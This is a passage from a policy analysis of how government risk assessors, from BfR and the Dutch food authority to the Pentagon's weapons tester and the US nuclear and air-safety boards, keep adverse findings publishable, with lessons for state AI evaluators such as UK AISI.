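The position of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) is close to that of an AI evaluator with legal protection inside a ministry that promotes AI. In 2011 BfR reported that fragments of lead bullets in game meat could be an added health risk for people who ate a lot of it, and advised young children, pregnant women and women planning a pregnancy not to eat game shot with lead. The finding was awkward for hunters, whose interests fall within the agriculture ministry's work, but the ministry didn't stop the warning. Germany still failed to pass a national rule to reduce lead in hunting ammunition in 2021, when the governing parties couldn't agree on a wider reform of the hunting law.

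BfR has also shown that scientists can restrict publication without a minister's help. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. BfR, which disagreed, wrote a short commentary on glyphosate. FragDenStaat, a group that helps people request official documents, obtained the commentary and put it online. BfR argued that this infringed its copyright, and a court in Cologne temporarily banned the publication in 2019. More than 40,000 people then asked BfR for their own copies. An appeal court ruled for FragDenStaat in 2021.

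BfR had already made its general view of glyphosate public, so it was not hiding its conclusion. But a ban on ministerial instructions did not make the institute release a document it wanted to control. An evaluator can also use its independence to publish less than the public would like.

### Dutch assessors inside the inspectorate

The Netherlands put its assessors inside the food authority, which also inspects businesses and enforces the rules. The *Wet onafhankelijke risicobeoordeling Voedsel en Waren Autoriteit* (Eerste Kamer, 2006) was meant to keep the authority's risk assessments independent. The government's review, *Verslag Wet onafhankelijke risicobeoordeling Voedsel en Waren Autoriteit*, explains that the law gave this work to one unit, BuRO. BuRO's advice and research got legal protection, while the authority's inspectors remained under a minister.

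The law also requires regular checks. It came into force on 1 August 2006, and article 12 required a report on its effects within five years. The government sent that report to parliament on 1 September 2011 (Tweede Kamer, *Werking van de Wet onafhankelijke risicobeoordeling Voedsel en Waren Autoriteit*, 2011). Dialogic, an outside firm, later evaluated the law again. An advisory council monitors the unit's independence and the quality of its science. The agriculture minister reported that the council had concluded that BuRO's advice from 2020 met both standards (Tweede Kamer, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit (NVWA)*, 2022).

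That is encouraging, but the council judged the advice BuRO had issued, so its findings provide little information about risks BuRO never examined. The council's reports also reach parliament slowly and through the government. The one for 2023 and 2024 arrived on 17 March 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit (NVWA)* (2026).

A scandal over eggs in the summer of 2017 exposed a gap between the protected unit and the rest of the authority. The authority announced that eggs from many Dutch farms contained fipronil, an insecticide that farmers may not use on animals kept for food. It published the codes of the affected eggs, supermarkets removed eggs from their shelves, and farmers lost a great deal of money. The authority belonged to the economics ministry at the time, so it was publishing bad news about an industry its host department supported.

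The authority received an anonymous tip in November 2016 that a company was using fipronil in poultry houses, but did not follow up on the possible danger to food. An official committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former minister, concluded in 2018 that the industry, the authority and the ministries had all given food safety too little attention. The 2006 law protects how BuRO assesses a risk, but that protection made no difference while the tip stayed with people whose main concern was something other than food safety.

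Whether the law applies also depends on the subject. In September 2024 the government had a draft bill, *Voorstel van wet tot wijziging van de Wet onafhankelijke risicobeoordeling* (2024), that would extend the law to animal welfare and animal health. An AI evaluator whose protection covered only cyber-attacks and weapons would need a similar extension before it tested, for example, how chatbots affect mental health.

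### When policymakers ignore the assessors

Critics of separating assessment from policy argue that it produces honest reports that nobody has to act on. They can cite the German hunters, who kept using lead bullets. Similarly, in 2013 EFSA published stricter guidance for testing whether pesticides harm bees. Pesticide makers objected that few products would pass, and the member states never adopted the full guidance. When the Commission proposed using only part of it in 2019, the European Parliament rejected the plan as too weak.

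Assessors inside a ministry can be ignored too, and outsiders are less likely to find out. The vets who identified BSE worked for the ministry that made farming policy, yet ministers first heard about the disease about seven months later, in June 1987. EFSA's advice has also led to action several times. After EFSA warned about three neonicotinoid insecticides, which can harm bees, the EU restricted them in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018.

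Ministers may have good reasons to reject scientific advice, since a ban can do more harm than it prevents, but accountability requires them to give those reasons. EU law on genetically modified food requires the Commission to explain any decision that departs from EFSA's opinion. The FSA's founders expected British ministers to do the same, but by convention rather than law.

UK AISI already has the separation that the critics worry about, but it lacks the compensating right to publish advice that ministers or companies have rejected. Readers of EFSA's opinions can at least compare them with the decisions that followed and ask what happened in between.

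Separation can also make politicians too deferential. The BSE inquiry found that the government sometimes sent questions to outside experts when its own staff could have reached a better decision sooner. The government then treated Southwood's cautious opinion as conclusive. A minister who says he is only following the science can avoid explaining how much risk he has decided to accept, and the scientists may have to defend a policy they didn't choose.

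## Case histories from weapons testing, nuclear power and aviation

The United States has tried two ways of protecting people who test things their own government wants to succeed. Congress kept the weapons tester inside the Defense Department and gave its reports legal protection. It moved safety work on nuclear power and air accidents to separate bodies.

### A tester inside the Pentagon

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. Soldiers in Vietnam had died because their M16 rifles jammed, and many lawmakers thought the armed services were still buying weapons without testing them properly. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The services run most of the tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans, can send observers, and writes its own assessment of whether a weapon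 works in realistic combat conditions.

DOT&E is the closest match to an AI evaluator in a ministry that promotes AI. The Pentagon chooses a weapon, asks Congress for the money and defends the project for years, while also employing the DOT&E staff who evaluate it. But the Pentagon also has to use the weapons it buys in combat, so some of its leaders want to know about faults. A ministry trying to attract AI investors has less reason to want to know about faults in AI systems.

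Under the 1983 law, now the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and can see any Pentagon record they consider necessary.

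The director can also communicate directly with the defence secretary, though Congress has weakened this access. The law originally had the director report to the secretary "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that provision in 1993, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A year later it gave the director the right to send views directly to the secretary without anyone's permission.

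The rules for major weapons are stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, the Pentagon can't decide to start full production until the director has reported on the weapon and the defence committees in Congress have received the report. They must get it "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the secretary did. The secretary can add comments but can't edit the text. An official who withholds an unfavourable report therefore also delays full production, which he usually wants to avoid. UK AISI has no such leverage, because developers can launch a model without waiting for its report.

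The director must also send an annual report to the secretary, the armed services and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. The services can comment on a draft, but the director sets the deadline for comments and can send the report without them.

Some of what DOT&E learns is classified, because an enemy could exploit it. Since 1994 the director has had to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report. But that version could still contain "controlled unclassified information", which officials can keep from the public even though it is not secret. Under President Biden the Pentagon moved to put this label on the reports, but abandoned the plan after a public backlash, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* In 2022 Congress required a version with neither classified nor controlled unclassified information.

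This law requires the director only to send that version to Congress. A separate law on reports to Congress requires that it be put online. POGO, a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, cites that second law in its analysis.

### Microsoft's goggles

In 2022 DOT&E reported on goggles that Microsoft was making for the army, based on its HoloLens headset. The goggles showed soldiers maps, night vision and other information, and the contract was worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. In a field test, soldiers suffered headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and more than 80% of those who felt unwell did so within three hours. DOT&E also reported that few soldiers accepted the goggles or thought they helped with the mission.

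Congress then refused the army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 pairs, and gave it $40 million to develop a better version. The army already knew about some of the problems, so the report may not have been decisive. But its adverse finding about a large technology company and one of the department's most prominent projects reached Congress, which controlled the money. The public learned of the report in October 2022, about three months before the annual report came out, because Bloomberg obtained a summary.

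### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

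The office had filled 106 of its 126 civilian posts at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The fall exaggerates the loss of oversight because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Some posts have since returned. GAO's breakdown by unit adds up to 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January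 2026.

Hegseth did all this without changing the director's legal powers. The law already entitled the director to "sufficient" staff, but nobody had defined how many that was. In the defence law for 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work. The administration then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

The protections for individual reports are also limited to major programmes. The Pentagon has a faster route, called the middle tier, for prototypes and quick purchases. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route, according to figures Senator Elizabeth Warren's office took from the GAO audit. Staff worried that the services might choose the middle tier to avoid some tests.

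Even so, DOT&E kept publishing bad news. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, and the table compares the report's verdicts with those of the previous nine years. "Suitable" means roughly that troops can keep the weapon working and use it safely.

| Verdict | Weapons judged, year to September 2025 | Share that passed | Weapons judged per year, previous nine years | Share that passed |
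|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective in combat | 11 | 36% | About 19 | 53% |
| Suitable | 13 | 23% | About 18 | 48% |
| Able to survive attack | 12 | 50% | About 15 | 30% |

There is no sign in these results that the office rated weapons leniently to please Hegseth. The pass rate for effectiveness was lower than before, though with only 11 weapons the drop could be chance. If each weapon had the earlier 53% chance of passing, four or fewer would pass about one time in five.

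More worryingly, DOT&E judged the effectiveness of about 40% fewer weapons than in an average earlier year, although the staff cuts affected only the last four months of the period. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, it lacked the data for at least one full verdict. The report is dated March, after the January deadline, though the long government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain some of the delay. The next annual report will be a better test of the cuts' effect because it will cover a full year with the smaller staff.

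On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, gave the order, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg article. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection.

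The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This worry is reasonable, since details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. But POGO found that the files were still at their old web addresses on 17 August, and has since posted links to them. A foreign intelligence service could easily have found them, though an ordinary reader might have assumed they were gone. A defence official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public.

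The law protects DOT&E's director from the officials who buy weapons. It was little help here, because the director herself gave the order.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission helped private companies build nuclear power stations while also licensing those stations and writing their safety rules. It was an independent commission rather than part of a ministry, so the conflict of interest lay within the agency.

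In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the harm a severe reactor accident could cause. The worst case was about 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents partly because of these figures, since private insurers wouldn't cover losses that large.

That law was due for renewal in the mid-1960s, by which time companies were planning much bigger reactors. The AEC asked Brookhaven to update its study in 1964, and some officials hoped that better knowledge would lower the estimates. Instead, the update found that an accident could, in the worst case, kill as many as 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

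The AEC never finished or published the update. In 1965 its chairman told the congressional committee on atomic energy, without giving the numbers, that the damage would be no less than in the 1957 study and could be substantially greater. The documents stayed out of public view until 1973, when critics of nuclear power were demanding them under the Freedom of Information Act.

The AEC had a scientific objection to publishing. The new study's worst case assumed that the safety systems and the containment building had failed, and nobody could say how unlikely that was. A newspaper might have reported its estimate of 45,000 deaths as a forecast. But the 1957 study had the same weakness, and the AEC had published it with an explanation. The main difference was that the new numbers were much worse and came when the industry was about to expand.

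The Atomic Energy Commission case is stronger evidence than the BSE case of suppression by a body with a promotional mandate. The scientists had done the work and the commission knew the results, but it told Congress only their general direction. The case also fits the theory that an agency neglects a goal it can't easily measure, since the commission could count new reactors but not the accidents it had prevented.

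Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, partly because it had suppressed studies. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and nuclear power development went to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

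In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a large reactor safety study started by its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), after reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Withdrawing it would have been difficult for the AEC. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and concluded that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and their habits didn't change immediately after the split.

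### Air accidents and the aviation regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents, including any mistakes by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the board opened in 1967, it depended for money and administrative support on the Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA.

In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The NTSB, which was free to publish its advice, recommended changes to the door. The FAA did not have to follow that advice, and it left the manufacturer to make the changes voluntarily. In March 1974 a similar failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people.

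Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The transportation secretary must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board also sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the president, so lawmakers can see what it asked for before any White House cuts.

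Until 1996, the FAA also had a duty to promote aviation. In February of that year, some of its staff suggested in a memo that ValuJet, a low-cost airline, should have to requalify for its licence. Senior officials didn't act on the memo. In May, a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary assured the public that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it in June. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation that autumn.

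After the wording changed, the FAA still relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of certifying aircraft, including Boeing 737 MAX jets, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Deleting a promotional mandate is probably the weakest of these reforms, because it changes officials' stated goals but leaves them dependent on the same people.

### Surviving hostile leaders

DOT&E's legal protection lasted four decades because enough members of Congress wanted its reports. The weapons industry's allies tried to abolish the office in the mid-1990s, and a later draft law would have required it not to slow weapons programmes unnecessarily. Both attempts failed. Hegseth succeeded without a new law because he already controlled the office's staffing. To withstand him, DOT&E would have needed a minimum staff level set in law, a budget he couldn't cut, a Congress willing to enforce both,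 and a director who wanted the public to read its reports.

Separation protects staff and money from a hostile department head, but much less from a hostile president. By law, the president may dismiss members of the NRC and the NTSB only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, and in June he dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without publicly showing that either dismissal met any of these grounds. He had also ordered the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power. The order brought back some of the promotional pressure that Congress had tried to remove in 1974.

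Both bodies have five seats, so their work can continue after a president removes one member. DOT&E has a single director, so a new director can change the office's policy on the first day. An AI evaluator led by one person has the same weakness, wherever it is housed.

The NTSB kept its access to evidence after leaving its parent department because it can compel airlines and manufacturers to hand over records. DOT&E has a similar right to the Pentagon's data. UK AISI and the American centre have no such power over AI developers. If either became fully independent without gaining that power, it might lose any help that being in government gives it in obtaining models.

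The benefit of housing an evaluator outside a ministry also depends on where the main threat comes from. A minister who wants to protect an investment deal would find it harder to silence an outside evaluator. The reported American halt of June 2026 is a different problem, because the White House was already involved in running the centre, and a president can also pressure separate agencies.

Under either arrangement, a finding is harder to suppress once outsiders have a copy. Only the AEC and its laboratory held the 1965 reactor study, and the public did not see it for eight years. When DOT&E took down its annual reports in 2026, Congress already had copies, and POGO had made the reports public again by the end of August.

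## Surveys of government scientists and statistical tests of independence

Most of the disputes in the case histories became public because someone resigned, sued or leaked a document. Pressure that nobody resisted would not come to light this way. Researchers have looked for it by surveying government scientists confidentially and by checking market prices, the careers of agency heads and the published figures.

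### Drug reviewers in 2006

The *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006) asked scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about pressure at work. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) is an American campaign group, and PEER represents public employees who work on the environment. They mailed the questionnaire to 5,918 scientists and received 997 replies (17%), according to California Healthline's *FDA Scientists Report Pressure To Alter Findings*.

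One question was whether anyone had asked the scientists, "for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or their conclusions in an FDA document. Of those who answered, 145 said this had happened, 642 said it never had, and 178 said the question did not apply to them. The 145 were 15% of all who answered, or 18% excluding those who said the question did not apply. More than half of the 145 said it seldom happened.

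A "yes" shows that a scientist remembered a request and thought it improper. The manager might have described it as a request to remove a claim that went beyond the data. The answer doesn't show whether the scientist complied or what the FDA eventually published. The FDA objected that some questions were leading, and that nobody knew how many respondents took part in agency decisions. These criticisms are fair, but it is unlikely that all 145 people misunderstood their managers.

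Answers about other people's cases are weaker evidence. About 47% of respondents knew of at least a few cases in which commercial interests had improperly changed, or tried to change, FDA decisions. About 43% said the same of political appointees at the FDA or its parent department. Hundreds of people can know about the same notorious case, so these figures are a poor measure of how common such cases were.

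The survey also supports the idea that staff adjust their work without being ordered to. Among respondents who thought the questions applied to them, about 20% said FDA decision-makers had explicitly asked them to give outsiders incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information, and about 26% felt that decision-makers implicitly expected it.

In the same survey, only 21% of respondents agreed that they could publish in scientific journals whether or not their work fitted the agency's policies, while 28% disagreed. The rest had no opinion, perhaps because they had never tried.

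### Canada's "Big Chill"

In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a union representing government scientists, had a polling company invite 15,398 members to take an online survey. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reports that 4,069 of them, about 26%, took it. By then, Stephen Harper's government had replaced the compulsory census form, and newspapers had reported several cases of officials stopping scientists from giving interviews.

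The results were much worse than the FDA's. Ninety per cent said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 37% said managers or press officers had stopped them from answering a question within their expertise in the previous five years. Almost half knew of cases where their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression.

The survey also asked scientists how often anyone had requested that they exclude or alter technical information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons. The headline figure, 24%, is the share who answered "often" or "sometimes", and it includes requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments. The figure for requests from managers and politically appointed staff alone was 19%, which better measures interference from above.

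One respondent described an instruction that a search for written orders would have missed. Managers told staff "off the record" to send all questions about some delayed climate data to the press office, because an email could have come out in an access-to-information request.

Most of the scientists (61%) accepted some limits on sharing findings, for example on national security grounds, while 37% thought the government should always share them without restriction. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports that after the government changed in 2015, the new prime minister, Justin Trudeau, told his science minister to ensure that scientists could speak freely. This suggests he thought the complaints had some basis, although criticising his predecessor's record also suited him.

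### When almost nobody replies

PIPSC gave its results a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. That covers random sampling error, but not the possibility that people with a grievance are more likely to respond. If managers had pressed 10% of an agency's scientists to change their work, and those scientists were three times as likely as their colleagues to respond, they would make up 25% of the responses.

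The bias can also lower the result. If frightened staff are half as likely to reply, a result of 25% would mean a true share of about 40%. The FDA survey alone can't rule out a true share as low as about 2.5% or as high as 86%, though neither is plausible. The low figure assumes that none of the scientists who never replied or left the question blank had received an improper request, and the high figure assumes that all of them had.

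Response rates were lowest in the Union of Concerned Scientists' latest survey of federal scientists, which covered six agencies in September and October 2022. *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) reports 1,828 replies from 46,616 people, a response rate of 3.9%, with only 2.1% at the FDA. In 2018 the Union offered a similar survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies (Union of Concerned Scientists 2018). *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (2018) reports nearly 5,000 responses, or about 8%.

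The 2022 survey invitations went to work email addresses, each invitation had a unique identifying code, and the agencies' leaders knew about the survey in advance. Nervous employees therefore had reasons to delete the invitation, whatever the organisers promised about confidentiality.

Of those who answered, 26% said someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words from their scientific work. This is a milder complaint than that in the FDA survey, since an author can drop a phrase without changing a conclusion. Sixteen per cent said someone had asked or told them to avoid contentious topics, and 23% said they had censored themselves without being asked or told to.

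The share of scientists who reported being asked to omit words was similar in 2018, under President Trump, and in 2022, under President Biden. It rose at three agencies and fell at the other three. This fits poorly with the American case histories, in which a change of president made a large difference. Much everyday pressure may come from career managers and press officers, who stay when the president leaves. Another possible explanation is that different kinds of people responded in the two years.

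The 2022 survey predates Trump's second term. In *One Year in, the Anti-Science Agenda of the Trump Administration Is Evident*, the Union's analyst Barbati-Dajches (2026) counted 562 "attacks on science" between 20 January 2025 and 6 March 2026, compared with the 206 the group counted in his whole first term. But these counts depend on what the Union, a campaign group, considers an attack and on which incidents it hears about.

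The ocean and weather agency, NOAA, lets its scientists speak to the media without prior approval, but only 34% of its respondents said they didn't need approval. This suggests a gap between formal and actual independence. Some of the others may never have had to ask, but staff who don't know they have this freedom are unlikely to give many interviews that are awkward for the agency.

### Academics under contract

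The survey with the highest response rate covered British academics whom government departments had hired to evaluate their policies. For *Evaluation under contract*, LSE GV314 Group and Page (2014) received 204 replies to 357 emails, or 57%. The LSE GV314 Group consisted of staff and students at the London School of Economics.

About 52% of respondents said the department had sought substantial changes to the draft findings, meaning changes that affected how readers would interpret or weigh them. Of the 89 who described their response to such requests, 74% had compromised, 20% had made the changes and 5% had refused.

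The requests had little visible effect on the reports' conclusions. Of the academics who received no request, 46% said their report had supported the policy, compared with 52% of those who compromised. Several respondents said they had compromised on wording but not on substance. They had an interest in saying so, because an academic's reputation depends on not giving in to a client.

The much earlier stage of setting the research questions seemed to matter most. Reports supported the department's policy 50% of the time when the department set the questions alone and 57% when it set them jointly with the academics, but only 23% when it left them to the academics. This difference is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error, though departments may have kept tighter control of studies of policies that were already going well.

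Some respondents gave examples of this control. One department replaced the places researchers had planned to study with places more sympathetic to the policy. Another wouldn't let them compare a government scheme with a realistic control group. An AI evaluator's department could similarly influence a report by choosing which safeguards to test, even if every sentence in the report were true. The Canadian census and the removal of nutrition from Britain's Food Standards Agency also suggest that governments have less need to edit findings when they control which questions are asked.

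The LSE GV314 Group also read 206 published evaluations. Reports by researchers inside government were positive 62% of the time, compared with 52% for university academics. Of the comparisons in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of housing an evaluator in a department. However, it covers only 40 in-house reports and 58 academic ones, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In-house researchers may also have published only their more favourable reports.

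The survey leaves out commercial consultants, who probably depend more on government contracts than academics do. None of those the group first approached replied.

The table shows how much the results depend on the question. For the first two surveys, it leaves out people who said the question did not apply to them.

| Survey | Replies | Request | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA scientists, 2006 | 997 of 5,918 (17%) | Alter or exclude information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons | 18% ever; 9% if "seldom" doesn't count |
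| Canadian government scientists, 2013 | 4,069 of 15,398 (26%) | Much the same, from a wider range of people | 57% ever; 32% if "rarely" doesn't count |
| British academics, published 2014 | 204 of 357 (57%) | Make substantial changes to findings | 52% |
| Scientists at six US agencies, 2022 | 1,828 of 46,616 (4%) | Omit politically contentious words | 26% |

### Research that departments could not find

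In *Missing Evidence* (2016), the former judge Stephen Sedley tried to directly count unpublished research that the British government had paid outsiders to do. The campaign group Sense about Science set up his inquiry after several departments published awkward studies late.

His team used the Freedom of Information Act to ask 24 departments for lists of their studies. Only four provided a full list, and ten, including the Cabinet Office, said that finding the information would cost too much. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, UK AISI's partner since 2025, said the search might take 160 working days.

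Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but good evidence that they had delayed it. In June 2013 the environment department received a study of food banks. The next month a welfare minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more food banks. The study, which linked food bank use to financial crises and benefit changes, came out in February 2014. Civil servants had also analysed whether immigration put British workers out of jobs. The government published that analysis two days after the BBC reported that the prime minister's office was blocking it.

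Some delays had little to do with the finding itself. The prime minister's advisers kept a timetable of announcements, known as the Grid, and reports needed a slot on it. Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, told the inquiry that officials held back a 200-page report on mental health because two pages linked depression to the recession, which clashed with a major speech on the economy.

In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter read Sedley's inquiry as evidence of disorganisation more than of a plan to hide research. That is a fair reading of the cases Sedley could examine, but most had reached him through the press, and any study a department had successfully kept hidden would not be among them. Without complete lists of studies, he couldn't calculate what share came out late or whether critical ones took longer.

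Sedley's findings are consistent with the Food Standards Agency case, in which officials also delayed an awkward result, the naming of supermarkets, but did not abandon it. The American reactor study of 1965, by contrast, stayed hidden for eight years. One reason for the difference may be that Sedley looked only at outside research. Academics keep a copy of their work and can complain, as the food bank researchers did. UK AISI's testers are civil servants, and Sedley excluded research by government staff, partly because it is hard to separate from confidential advice to ministers.

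Sedley wanted a public register of all externally commissioned studies. The economist Jonathan Portes warned him that stricter rules could lead ministers to commission less independent research, though Sedley noted that departments with registers were among the most active in research. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the register a year later, the minister answered that departments could already publish their research (Hansard, 2017). Unpublished government research was therefore already hard to count in Britain before UK AISI's unpublished tests raised the same problem.

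### What currency traders seemed to know

Until July 2017, British ministers and officials could see important economic figures a day before the public. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used the end of that access to test for leaks. If officials had been leaking figures, the pound should have moved before each release in the direction the figures implied, and this should have stopped when the access ended.

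They measured how surprising each figure was with

*S* = (*A* − *E*) / *σ*,

where *A* is the published figure, *E* is the middle forecast by professional economists, and *σ* is the typical size of a surprise. They then compared these surprises with movements in the price of pound–dollar futures from 2012 to 2019. A good surprise can't push up the price half an hour before its release unless some traders already have an idea of it.

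Until July 2017, market prices moved before three of the four official releases that affected the market: consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. The movement became clear about 30 minutes before publication and made up about 42% of the total price change. After the rule changed, this early movement shrank by about 94%. The reaction at the moment of release grew by about 32%, which is consistent with less news leaking out early.

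Two private business surveys serve as a comparison because officials never had early access to them. Prices didn't move ahead of those releases even before 2017. Kurov and colleagues also checked that the Brexit referendum didn't explain the change.

This is the strongest statistical evidence that a publication rule had an effect in practice, but it doesn't identify a leaker. Traders may have become worse at forecasting at the same time, though there is no obvious reason why they would. The period after the change includes only about 30 releases of each figure. It is also puzzling that prices showed no clear movement before the release of the economic growth figure, even though about 50 people saw it early by 2015, up from 10 or 11 in 2009.

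The study is about leaks, not interference. A minister who sees a report early might leak it to a friend in finance or press its authors to soften it, and only the leak would move the pound. The study therefore supports ending early access but does not show that early access distorted any figures. A similar test on AI evaluations would need many reports on publicly traded companies, and UK AISI has named models in only a handful of its reports.

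### Legal protection and early departures

In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether legal independence makes regulatory agencies more independent in practice. They scored the laws governing agencies in many countries for formal independence, using features such as the rules on appointing and dismissing an agency's head. As a sign of actual independence, they looked at whether heads left office early. Agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. The rule of law in the country and the number of political actors who would have to agree to change the law also mattered.

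This is evidence that written rules have some effect. It also helps explain why similar rules worked differently in different places. The Dutch planning bureaus operate under coalition governments whose parties watch one another, while Greek courts pursued Andreas Georgiou for years despite a law guaranteeing his office's independence.

The study's main weakness is that it uses early departures to measure independence. A head who never annoys a minister doesn't need protection and may serve a full term. The director of the Pentagon's testing office kept her job in 2026 while ordering the removal of 25 years of reports from its website, so she would count as independent on this measure. By contrast, the US labour statistics bureau lost its head in 2025 and continued to publish unfavourable figures. The study also covers regulators, which mainly make decisions. It can't show that a fixed term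 for UK AISI's directors would lead to more adverse findings.

### First digits

In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues used Benford's law to look for signs of manipulation in the data. Under this law, which applies to many natural collections of figures, the expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9.

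The pattern arises in quantities that grow by percentages and cover a wide range. A debt of €1 billion has to double before its first digit changes to 2, while a debt of €9 billion needs to grow by only 11% to reach €10 billion. People who invent numbers often spread the first digits too evenly.

Rauch and his colleagues examined figures member states reported to Eurostat between 1999 and 2009 that were relevant to the EU's deficit rules. Greece's figures departed further from the expected pattern than those of any other euro country. This agrees with the Greek case history, since the period covers the years of misreporting before Georgiou took over.

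The test is more useful for choosing which countries to audit than for proving fraud. Some country will rank last even if all of them report honestly, and an innocent change in accounting methods can change the distribution of digits. Greece's misreporting was also public knowledge before the study appeared, so the test was not how it was discovered. A government could avoid detection by omitting an expensive item and reporting everything else accurately.

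Benford's law is of almost no use for AI evaluations. Most test scores are percentages between 0 and 100, often from a few dozen runs, and nobody expects their first digits to follow it. If evaluators published hundreds of scores, outsiders could instead check whether suspiciously many fell just below the level that triggers a warning.

### Nobody has the view from inside

All four surveys ended before UK AISI opened in November 2023, so none covers the staff of a government AI evaluator. It is unclear whether anyone has since asked those staff about pressure to change findings. Public information comes from a few individuals, such as the two former officials who told the Associated Press about informal reporting to the White House.

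A survey of AI evaluators' staff would be difficult to run. The LSE group couldn't compare departments without risking its respondents' anonymity, and the evaluators are much smaller than departments. If 7 people on a team of 40 replied, their director could probably guess who had complained.

Survey researchers can protect staff who are asked whether they have experienced pressure by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person experienced pressure. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the best estimate is that 20% of staff have experienced pressure. But even if all 100 members of an evaluator's staff took part, the true share could be anything from almost none to more than a third.

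## Which safeguards keep negative results publishable

A staff survey can measure the pressure on an evaluator's testers, but getting an adverse finding to the public requires rules that protect it. Without them, nobody may run the test or write up the result, someone may delay or soften the report, or the evaluator may release the finding only as part of an aggregate. No single safeguard prevents all of these problems.

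### Rules about reports

A statutory power to publish lets the evaluator decide when to release a report and how to word it, as the Food Standards Agency can. Ministers and press officers cannot then block or soften a finished report. In the earlier example of five people who each stop one finding in ten, removing the veto from three of them raises the share published from about 59% to 81%. The main risk is that a mistaken report could hurt a company, so the company needs a short period to point out errors. The power is also useless if the evaluator chooses not to use it, so the law should also require it to publish by a deadline.

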